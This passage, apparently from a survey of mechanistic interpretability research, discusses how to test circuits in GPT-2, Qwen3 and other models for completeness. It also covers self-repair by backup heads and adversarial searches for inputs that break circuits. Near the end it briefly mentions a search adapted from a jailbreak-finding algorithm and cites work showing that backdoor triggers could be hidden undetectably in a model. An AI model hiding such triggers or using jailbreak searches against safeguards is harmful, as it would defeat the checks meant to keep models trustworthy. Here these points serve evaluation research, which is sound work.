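Only one of the four circuits from trained networks passed the independence test, and it comes from a toy model with two layers and no MLPs. Both GPT-2 small circuits failed. The circuit for the sentences about two people had also failed Wang and colleagues' own greedy search two years earlier, so two different tests indicate that components outside it still matter once heads inside it are ablated.

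The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. A pass means only that the test did not detect any dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it misses real dependence. The two compiled models probably could not have failed. Their score is the distance between the model's output and the correct one, and a compiled model makes essentially no errors, so the score hardly varies and there is little or no dependence to detect.

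The same problem makes the test miss the clearest case of redundancy. Suppose again that both paths of the two-path network deliver a 1 on every input. The full model always produces the right output, and so does Q with P knocked out. Neither score varies, so the two scores are statistically independent. P therefore meets the test's criterion, even though Q can do the entire task alone.

For both GPT-2 small circuits, Shi and colleagues also compared knocking out the circuit with knocking out the entire model, in each case by substituting activations from a corrupted prompt. Knocking out the entire model did less damage. The two runs differ only in whether the complement keeps its normal activations or gets corrupted ones, so its normal activations must have moved the score further from the intact model's. This did not happen with zero ablation, and they warn that the result may reflect quirks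 of the dataset.

Still, both GPT-2 small circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so removing a random tenth of the edges usually does more harm than removing everything the researchers left out. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the circuit for choosing a later year, and about a fifth from the one for sentences about two people, without making them much less faithful. A circuit can therefore include edges that add little to its score and still omit components that carry information about the task.

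### When the circuit outperforms the model

GPT-2 small dates from 2019. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) tested much larger circuits in three newer models with three to four billion parameters each. Most of the work is on Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads.

In Gao and Gao's task, the model has to learn labels from examples. The prompt contains sentences of two classes, such as pleasant and unpleasant, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". The model then labels one more sentence. Its score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one, measured in nats. A margin of 1 nat means the model gives the right label about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

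In their account, heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at the position of its label. About ninety "reader" heads then find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and later heads turn this information into the answer. Another two dozen or so "brake" heads counteract a bias towards whichever label came last.

To test the circuit, Gao and Gao replaced the output of every other head with its output on a different prompt that used the same two labels. They did this only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. All heads kept running normally at earlier positions, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. The margins in Qwen3-4B, worked out from the changes that Gao and Gao report, were:

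| Heads running at the final position | Margin with symbol labels (foo, bar) | Margin with rare-word labels (zorp, quil) |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| circuit of 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| circuit of 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| random set about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| none | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarise that the 79-head circuit keeps about 60% of the margin. This matches the result for rare words (59%), but the circuit keeps only about half with symbols. In both cases, it does far better than a random set of 79 heads.

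The 189-head circuit has more than twice the intact model's margin, so the 963 omitted heads must lower the margin when they are running. When Gao and Gao ablated the omitted heads one band of layers at a time, the margin rose for layers 20 to 27 and for layers 28 to 35, and fell slightly for the earlier layers. They infer that the omitted later heads act, on balance, as additional brakes. The final circuits in the other two models, SmolLM3-3B (122 heads) and Llama-3.2-3B (163 heads), also matched or beat the intact models.

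Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because leaving out the other heads there no longer hurts performance. Wang and colleagues defined completeness differently. Under their formula with K empty, the larger circuit scores worse than the 79-head one. Its gap from the model is 0.89 nats with symbols and 1.26 with rare words, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the smaller circuit. Gao and Gao also report a comparison with K equal to the whole circuit, in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Ablating the circuit's 189 heads at the final position lowered that model's margin by 0.61 nats with symbols and 1.00 with rare words, and ablating every head there lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00. These drops are almost equal, so on average the omitted heads could do none of the task on their own. The empty set and the whole circuit are only two of the 2¹⁸⁹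 subsets that the criterion covers.

The distinction between the two meanings of "complete" is important for a claim that the omitted heads have no influence. Gao and Gao's test shows that the circuit can work without the omitted heads in those layers, but also that these heads change the margin by more than the intact model's entire margin. Deleting them on the assumption that they have no effect would make the model much more confident in its answers.

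Gao and Gao also found that checking heads one at a time can be very misleading. When they ablated each of 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B separately, no head changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. They then ablated the 24 heads that ranked as the strongest brakes in this check together on new prompts. The margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. Testing these heads singly with a tolerance of 0.15 nats would have classified all of them as unimportant.

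The choice of substitute values distorted this test too. In an early version, Gao and Gao took the values from the next prompt in their file, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replaced heads still carried information about the right answer. With symbol labels, the 79-head circuit appeared to outperform the intact model by 0.49 nats. After they corrected the mistake, it fell short by 0.28 nats.

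### What a passed test establishes

A failed completeness test is more conclusive than a passed one. A single subset with a gap of 3.09 is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete for that ablation and those sentences, whereas a pass covers only the subsets that the researchers tried. If a share p of all subsets have large gaps, the chance that n random draws miss every one of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for ten draws and p = 26%. Finding no large gaps in ten random subsets therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that some 17 million of the 67 million subsets would fail.

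Drawing more random subsets strengthens the evidence, but it is not a practical way to show that every subset passes. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one subset in 67 million fails, a researcher would need about 200 million random draws, which is more work than testing each subset once. A greedy search is much better at finding failures, but when it finds none, it provides no estimate of how many subsets fail, because the subsets it tries are not a random sample.

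Even a test of every subset would cover only the inputs used. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from 15 templates. Gao and Gao found that changing the inputs can change which heads matter. When they used symbol labels, the omitted heads in layers 28 to 35 of Qwen3-4B seemed to contribute nothing useful. When they switched to meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and searched the same layers again, they found 37 more heads that affected the margin. Across all the layers they searched, the new labels added 110 heads to the circuit. With symbol labels, these heads had attended to the prompt in much the same way but had barely affected the answer.

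A passed completeness test therefore supports at most a statement such as "with mean ablation, for these subsets of the circuit and on sentences from these templates, switching on the components outside the circuit changed the average logit difference by no more than δ".

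## What does self-repair do to the evidence from ablation?

When researchers ablate one component, later components often change their outputs and make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It is one reason a circuit and the full model can score alike until researchers ablate the same heads in both. It also means that a small effect from an ablation doesn't show that the component matters little.

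### The heads that took over in GPT-2 small

Three heads in GPT-2 small contribute most of the signal for the answer in the sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads because each attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it to the output. They expected the model to fail the task when they knocked out all three at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

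They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output, without the name movers, and found other heads writing the right name. They called the eight strongest backup name mover heads. All eight were active before the knockout, even though they were called backups. Four already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, which would largely cancel out in the logit difference. One mainly copied the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

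*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the knockout again on its own prompts. Ablating the three name movers changed the average logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven heads' individual effects. Ablating these heads one at a time and adding up the results would therefore capture only about half of what the group contributes.

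### Larger models and ordinary text

Self-repair also occurs in a much larger model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They used resample ablation on whole attention layers and compared two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

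For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the top token's logit than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering that logit, lowered it less after the ablation. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest.

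Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and repeated the measurements in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

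Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablation removes all of it, so the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in late layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair more than replaced the head's contribution, so the model did better without it. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, that effect barely predicted the effect of ablating them. Averaged over a lot of text, though, the repair was incomplete, and ablating the heads still had a small effect.

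### How the loss is made up

Later attention heads can compensate for an ablation in two ways. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the three name movers. Negative heads normally push down the name that earlier heads promote, and they push it down less after the ablation. Backup heads work through a different mechanism. They have no large negative effect before the ablation, but add to the logit difference after it.

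Neurons can also compensate for an ablated head because they no longer cancel part of its effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call these neurons erasure neurons and found that a few of them often account for much of the repair. They examined the tokens where one late head in Llama-7B had its largest direct effects. On over 40% of these tokens, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied between tokens. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

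Some self-repair comes from rescaling, without any head or neuron changing its output. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. GPT-2 and Pythia do this in a step called LayerNorm, and Llama uses a close variant. A head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes it larger, so ablating the head tends to reduce S. Dividing by a smaller number magnifies everything that remains. For a head with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

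change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S′ is the scale after ablation. Take a logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, and a head that loses a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit changes by −0.21. Self-repair is then 0.29, so more than half of the head's contribution appears to have been replaced, although every other component is doing exactly what it did before.

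Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, but they offer this only as a rough guide. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, S shrank on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Rescaling changes a logit difference less than it changes a single logit, because the difference is usually smaller. If we replace the logit of 15 with GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, the first term is only 0.07, and the net change is −0.44. But rescaling also lets the complement affect the output in a way that a circuit diagram doesn't show. A component that writes nothing towards either name can still change S, which affects the logit difference.

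### Opposition that is already there

Two papers from the last two months argue that much of the response to ablation is already under way in the intact model, although the word "repair" suggests that it starts after the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four models of seven to nine billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the margin between the answers "true" and "false". They call these neurons the core. Instead of ablating the core outright, they moved its activation in steps from its value on the given statement (λ = 1), through the midpoint (λ = 0), to its value on the partner statement (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

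contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the component's response to the core. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, on true statements, the fitted values are −0.33 and −0.73:

| Core's activation | λ | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| as on the true statement | 1 | −1.06 |
| midpoint | 0 | −0.33 |
| as on the false partner | −1 | 0.40 |

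According to Ahmad and colleagues, this neuron was already opposing the core before the ablation, in proportion to the core's signal. Ablating the core to the midpoint removes what the neuron was opposing, so its contribution rises by 0.73, which might look like self-repair. Of the 81 later components they tested across the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core.

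They also tested ten later heads in GPT-2 small by varying two of the name movers. Seven fitted the line, all with negative slopes, so their effects moved in the opposite direction to the name movers'. The slope was −0.89 for a negative head, which lowers the right name's score in ordinary runs, and between −0.02 and −0.13 for the other six. Most of the measured response therefore came from the negative head.

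These results suggest that the response is gradual on average, rather than a switch. They don't show that it is exactly linear, because a slightly curved line predicted the intermediate steps better than a straight one. The fits also use averages over hundreds of prompts, which could look smooth even if a neuron switched on at a different point for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response in the four larger models to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. They measured a difference between logits, which rescaling affects less, and they swapped the core's value instead of removing it, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

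Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar pattern between whole layers without ablating anything. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added. Amplifying the previous layer's output made the next layer oppose it more. When they removed that output, some layers added a contribution in the direction of what was missing, which looks like self-repair. This pattern can't explain self-repair in general, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern.

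A component that opposes the answer in ordinary runs influences the output with or without ablation. A circuit that omits it leaves out something active on the inputs used to test the circuit. The harder case is a backup component that does nothing until another component fails.

### Two inferences that fail

Consider an invented network that outputs p + b + n. On every input tested, p is 1. The backup b is max(0, 1 − 2p), so it is 0 while p is 1 and becomes 1 if p falls to 0. The third component, n, is always 0. Ablation sets a component to 0:

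| Ablated | p | b | n | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p and n | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating p doesn't change the output, even though p supplies all of it in the intact network. So we can't infer from a harmless ablation that a component is not in use. And b, which is inactive in normal runs, produces the whole output once p is gone, so we can't assume that a component inactive in normal runs will stay inactive.

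In the intact network, b and n both output 0, ablating either one has no effect, and a small increase in either would raise the output by the same amount. Gong and colleagues prove that, in general, a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, the same effect when ablated alone and the same gradient as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on these three measurements can distinguish them.

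Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this for ordinary circuit discovery, because researchers only need to find the important components, and a few components are so much more important than the rest that partial repair rarely hides them. That is reasonable for explaining a behaviour, but a certificate also has to cover the components that look unimportant, including any whose loss the rest of the model fully repairs.

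Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of primary heads removed. They rank the candidates by how much more effect the ablation has in the second case. With the three name movers as the primary set, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method that uses only the intact model and 50% for chance. The figure was about 40% when the primary set was instead three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the heads they had found at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply.

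Their method also improved circuits in eight other models, from six architecture families, more than adding the same number of random heads did. But the researcher has to choose which heads to remove before the search. The search finds backups for that failure, and the number of possible failures grows exponentially with the number of heads, as it does for the subset criterion.

Not every circuit seems to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in four models for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. After deleting each circuit's edges, the researchers reran their search on the rest of the network and found no compact replacement, with scores close to zero in all four models. They acknowledge that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many more edges or appeared only on different data.

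### Why would a network have backups?

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness to missing parts. Chinchilla 7B also repairs itself, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it could still contribute in models that use it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover head grew as researchers fine-tuned the model on the task. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads are responsible, but did not test this. Whatever the cause, measurements of self-repair made before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards.

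McGrath and colleagues find the robustness puzzling because it seems to waste parameters on protection against a fault that never occurs when the model is used. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would make backups useful during training even if they have no use later.

Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation called iterative inference, in which each layer refines a provisional answer held in the residual stream. Several heads could then do the same job, such as moving a name. An early head would do the job and write a signal that it is done. If someone ablates that head, the signal is missing, and a later head does the job instead. In support, they found heads that contribute less when researchers add each head's own output back into its input. They also point out evidence against iterative inference as a general theory. For example, heads that copy information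 from the previous token don't seem to get repaired.

These explanations have different consequences for a certificate. If backups are left over from training, they may never act outside ablation experiments. But if iterative inference is right, they should act whenever earlier heads fail to do their task, and an unusual sentence might cause that failure as easily as an ablation.

### Could a backup seen only under ablation matter in use?

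Rushing and Nanda raise the main objection to reading too much into self-repair, which is that an ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce and that training did not prepare it to handle. The apparent repair may be a side effect, as it is with LayerNorm. If the name movers work on every input, a circuit may lose nothing by omitting the backups.

This concern has some basis for mean ablation. Ahmad and colleagues compared the values it gives the name movers with the values they take on two sentences with the names exchanged. The mean-ablated value fell outside the range between those two values in 40% of sentence pairs for one name mover and 8% for another. Ahmad and colleagues also tried graded steps well beyond this range, but they fitted their lines only within it, so the concern applies less to the slopes. It still applies to some extent, because a value from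 one prompt may never occur alongside the rest of the activations from the other.

The objection is consistent with the definition of no influence, which covers only the values that the complement takes on real inputs while the circuit is intact. In the invented network, if p is always 1 on a domain, b has no influence there. Observing p on a sample of inputs cannot guarantee that it is 1 on the whole domain, so anyone certifying the circuit for all inputs would have to prove it. The objection also doesn't help an engineer who plans to remove or edit heads, because the model will then run in the ablated state.

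Some evidence suggests that the backup heads act without any ablation. Half of them already resembled name movers on Wang and colleagues' sentences. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups sometimes move names on more general text, although they give no figures. They also found that the backups began moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, but this was another artificial intervention.

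A natural input could show that the model sometimes depends on the backups even when no one has disabled the name movers. In the unmodified model, the name movers would have to contribute almost nothing to the right name on that input, while the backups contributed a lot. Ablating only the backups would then have to lower the logit difference substantially. This would show that a circuit without the backups, such as Wang and colleagues' simpler 13-head circuit, omits components that sometimes matter.

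Less would be enough to refute the no-influence claim, because it covers cases where the complement's activations on one input are patched into another. Suppose the backups strongly promote "John" on some passage of ordinary text. Patching the whole complement's activations from that passage into the sentence about Mary could change the answer even while the name movers work normally, unless other parts of the complement cancel the effect. Rushing and Nanda's observation makes this plausible, but they did not try such a patch. If one such patch changed the answer, the claim would be false for any domain containing both inputs.

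## Does a circuit hold on unusual or deliberately chosen inputs?

A single patch can refute the claim that the components outside a circuit have no influence. The patch replaces those components' activations on one sentence with their activations on another. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried a million such patches for each of three published circuits and looked at the worst results as well as the average.

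### The worst of a million pairs

The circuits are the ones for the sentences about two people, for choosing a later year and for filling in code documentation. For each task, they drew 1,000 normal prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, and paired every normal prompt with every corrupted one. They resample-ablated every connection outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions for the normal prompt and the circuit's:

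| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about two people | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Code documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst pair for the first task, the input was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the components outside the circuit took their values from "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The intact model strongly favoured "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them", followed by "the" and "Daniel". If the divergence is in nats, the circuit gave "Tiffany" less than a millionth of the probability.

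"Them" is a sensible way to finish the other sentence, in which Daniel gives a drink to Samuel and Adam. It was the circuit's top prediction in eight of the ten worst pairs, so the complement had probably carried over the other sentence's answer. The logit difference between the two names would not show this failure, because "them" is neither name.

The results for code documentation were similar. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which described a function with a parameter named "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", although the function in the normal prompt had no such parameter.

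The circuit for choosing a later year did not fail in this way. Its top answer matched the full model's in all ten of its worst pairs, so a divergence of 5 can occur without any change in the top answer. The large divergences came from pairing normal prompts whose year was late in the century, such as 1694, with corrupted prompts whose year ended in 01. Few two-digit endings are later than 94 but nearly all are later than 01, so the patched values probably made the circuit spread its probability over too many endings.

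### Is it fair to mix sentences so freely?

The researchers who proposed these circuits had tested them with more closely matched prompts. For the sentences about two people, the corrupted sentence kept the same place and object and changed only the names. Free mixing also replaces information about the place and object, which the circuit was perhaps never meant to supply. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore repeated the test with a million matched pairs per task:

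| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about two people | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Code documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The objection is largely right about the averages. Matching the prompts removed almost 90% of the mean divergence for the sentences about two people and nearly all of the divergence for choosing a later year. But the worst cases for the other two circuits remained bad. For the sentences about two people, the maximum divergence was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

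Matching also changed the kind of failure. In one of the ten worst matched pairs, Alicia and Steven had fun at a hospital and Steven gave a kiss to someone. The model's top prediction was "Alicia" and the circuit's was "Steven", by a wide margin. In all ten pairs, the model predicted the right name and the circuit predicted the name of the person giving. Even comparing just the two names would be enough to detect this error.

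The fairer version depends on the claim being tested. Matched pairs suit the claim that the circuit picks the right name when the rest of the sentence is processed as usual. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend mixing because the published explanation of the circuit involves only names, so the place and object shouldn't matter. Mixing also suits the claim that the other components have no influence, as long as the domain includes the corrupted sentences.

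The patches act on connections, so a head can send its normal value to one later component and a patched value to another. No single input would put the network in that state. The results therefore apply most directly to claims that connections, rather than whole components, have no influence.

Eight of the ten worst matched pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and the other two involve a basketball. The dataset contains only eight objects, and when the researchers grouped the freely mixed pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly. They guess that some components outside the circuit are dormant in normal contexts and become active when romantic objects appear, but this doesn't explain the basketballs. Four of the ten worst matched pairs also have Rachel as the giver, so particular names may matter too.

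### Sentences that the model gets wrong

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary sentences on which GPT-2 small makes a mistake. Out of 100,000 sentences about two people, the model preferred the wrong name in 884. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on over 99% of the sentences but reproduce none of its errors, so they measured agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

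With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Three circuits found by automated searches matched between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. The test allows only two answers, so whenever a circuit failed to reproduce an error, it gave the right name, and ablating the components outside the circuit had corrected the model's mistake. GPT-2 small's answers on these sentences therefore depend on components outside the circuit, even though nobody designed the sentences to be difficult.

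Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that the model had chosen by similarly small margins, and the gap between the two remained for every circuit they tested on the sentences about two people. They matched the margins in case the errors were just narrow choices that any small disturbance would reverse.

Results elsewhere were more mixed. One circuit for code documentation matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 54.9% of the model's errors on a set of science questions and 80.0% of its right answers. Small margins may explain that gap, because the circuit matched only 46.7% of the right answers with margins as small as those of the errors.

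To find out what the 26-head circuit was missing, they searched for omitted heads that would make it reproduce more errors. They added 63, again counting a head separately at each token position, and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong:

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Right answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 14.2% | 99.3% |
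| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| Original, with a fixed bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

Random additions of the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. The improvement therefore came from these particular heads, not just from a larger circuit or a general tendency to choose the wrong name.

The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. For each error, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what those heads would have read from "snack", and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137.

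Much of the object's effect passes through the circuit's own S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Holding these heads' outputs fixed during the substitution eliminated 68 of the 107 corrections. In a second, smaller route, first-layer heads omitted from the circuit changed how later heads retrieved the right name.

This supports part of the earlier guess about romantic objects. The object affects the choice of name through heads outside the published circuit, although the explanation of that circuit gives it no role. Zhang and colleagues did not establish which aspect of the object's meaning causes this, so romance is only one possibility.

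Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised the share of errors that the resulting circuits reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### When both names occur twice

All these sentences still fit the original templates. Wang and colleagues also tried sentences designed to confuse GPT-2 small. They had described the circuit as finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. If an extra sentence also repeats the other name, this procedure no longer gives a clear answer. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4% on such sentences. However, they tested only the full model on these sentences.

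Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on similar sentences. In one version, "Mary was happy" comes before John gives Mary the drink. Another version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs more often than "John". They compared average logit differences over 200 sentences of each kind:

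| Sentences | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does much better than the model on the new sentences, even though the published description implies that it should fail, because ablation happens to add information that helps it.

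The circuit contains heads that detect repeated names, but it keeps only their connections from the second "John". The researchers left out the connections from other positions because they have little effect in the original sentences, where no other name occurs twice. Those connections matter when "Mary" is also repeated. In the intact model, one of the S-inhibition heads then divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, mean ablation removes the information about the repeated "Mary", so the head concentrates on "John" and reduces the name movers' attention to that name, leaving the correct answer, "Mary".

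Nainani and colleagues see this as a fairly encouraging result about how well circuits generalise. When they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same heads, with some additional edges. The original circuit's edges overlapped with those of the new circuits by 92% and 85%. Either kind of sentence would therefore lead a researcher to much the same conclusion about which heads GPT-2 small uses to choose a name.

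Omitted connections that made little difference on the original sentences lowered the average logit difference by almost 2 when "Mary" occurred three times. A certificate proving that these connections had no influence on the original templates would not have covered a prompt with two short, harmless sentences added.

Even rearranging a sentence can change which components matter. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt on which the model chose the right name. The circuits clustered by prompt format. In GPT-2, they depended strongly on the order of the two people's roles, while in Pythia they depended more on the wording.

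How much a single failure matters depends on what the circuit is for. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the model on one input and compute a very different function everywhere else. Adding edges can also worsen the match on one input while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall. So one mismatch is weak evidence that a circuit is a poor explanation, but it is enough to refute a claim that the circuit holds on every input.

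### Searching for an input that exposes the complement

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran what they call an adversarial evaluation by picking the worst cases from a random sample. Someone trying to defeat a circuit would search for a bad input directly. The sample also drew on only eight objects, so it couldn't contain anything very strange. They wonder, for example, what would happen if Mary had an atomic bomb to give away.

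In the notation from the start, M(x) is the model's logit difference and C(x; a₀) is the circuit's, with the complement held at fixed values a₀. The search looks for a prompt x that makes

J(x) = |M(x) − C(x; a₀)|

as large as possible. It could work like this:

1. Run the model and the circuit on a starting prompt and calculate J.
2. Calculate the gradient of J with respect to each token. This estimates how much J would change if a different token took its place.
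3. Pick a position in the prompt and choose a replacement, favouring tokens with high estimates.
4. Run both networks on the new prompt to find the real value of J, since the gradient gives only a linear approximation. Usually keep the replacement if J has risen.
5. Repeat until J exceeds the tolerance δ, or until the model and the circuit prefer different answers.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used a similar search to raise the logit of a chosen token. They adapted it from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Using the search to raise J instead would test a circuit.

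Testing the no-influence claim requires a search over pairs of prompts, x and x′. The circuit runs on x, the complement takes its values a(x′) from x′, and the search tries to maximise |M(x) − C(x; a(x′))|. Both prompts must stay within the domain the claim covers. If the claim is about the original templates, for example, the search can change names, places and objects but not add sentences. If the domain includes arbitrary text, many prompts will have no right answer, but the search can still use them because it only compares the circuit's output with the model's.

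A successful search yields a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network, but a failed search is much harder to interpret. Gradients estimate the effect of changing one token at a time, so they may not reveal a trigger that needs several tokens together. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Inputs that produce particular outputs exist, but finding one is computationally infeasible. Theoretical work on backdoors shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could hide a trigger in a model so that no efficient test would detect it.

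### What a random sample can guarantee

Random sampling supports a weaker but precise statement about most inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many independent samples one needs for an upper bound on a percentile of the divergence. Sort the n measured values from smallest to largest. To bound the p-th percentile, take the value at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. The probability that this value really is at least as large as the true percentile is

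Pr(B ≤ k − 1), where B follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p.

For the 99th percentile with a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 samples give 95% confidence. The bound is the sixth-largest sampled value. It can fail only if fewer than six samples come from the worst 1% of inputs. On average, 10.5 samples come from that group, and the chance of getting fewer than six is about 5%.

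The million freely mixed pairs reuse the same 1,000 normal and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so they aren't a million independent samples. The researchers suggest conservatively treating them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin. For the matched test, they drew a million pairs independently.

Even a perfect bound on the 99th percentile leaves out the worst 1% of inputs, where the divergence could be anything. More samples reduce this gap only slowly. Suppose that the complement takes over the answer on one input in a billion. The probability that a million samples miss it is

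(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999.

A 95% chance of finding the trigger even once would require about three billion samples. Yet a service that received a billion prompts a day from the same distribution would receive the trigger about once a day. A guarantee for every input requires a proof, like those of Hadad and colleagues for small networks.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

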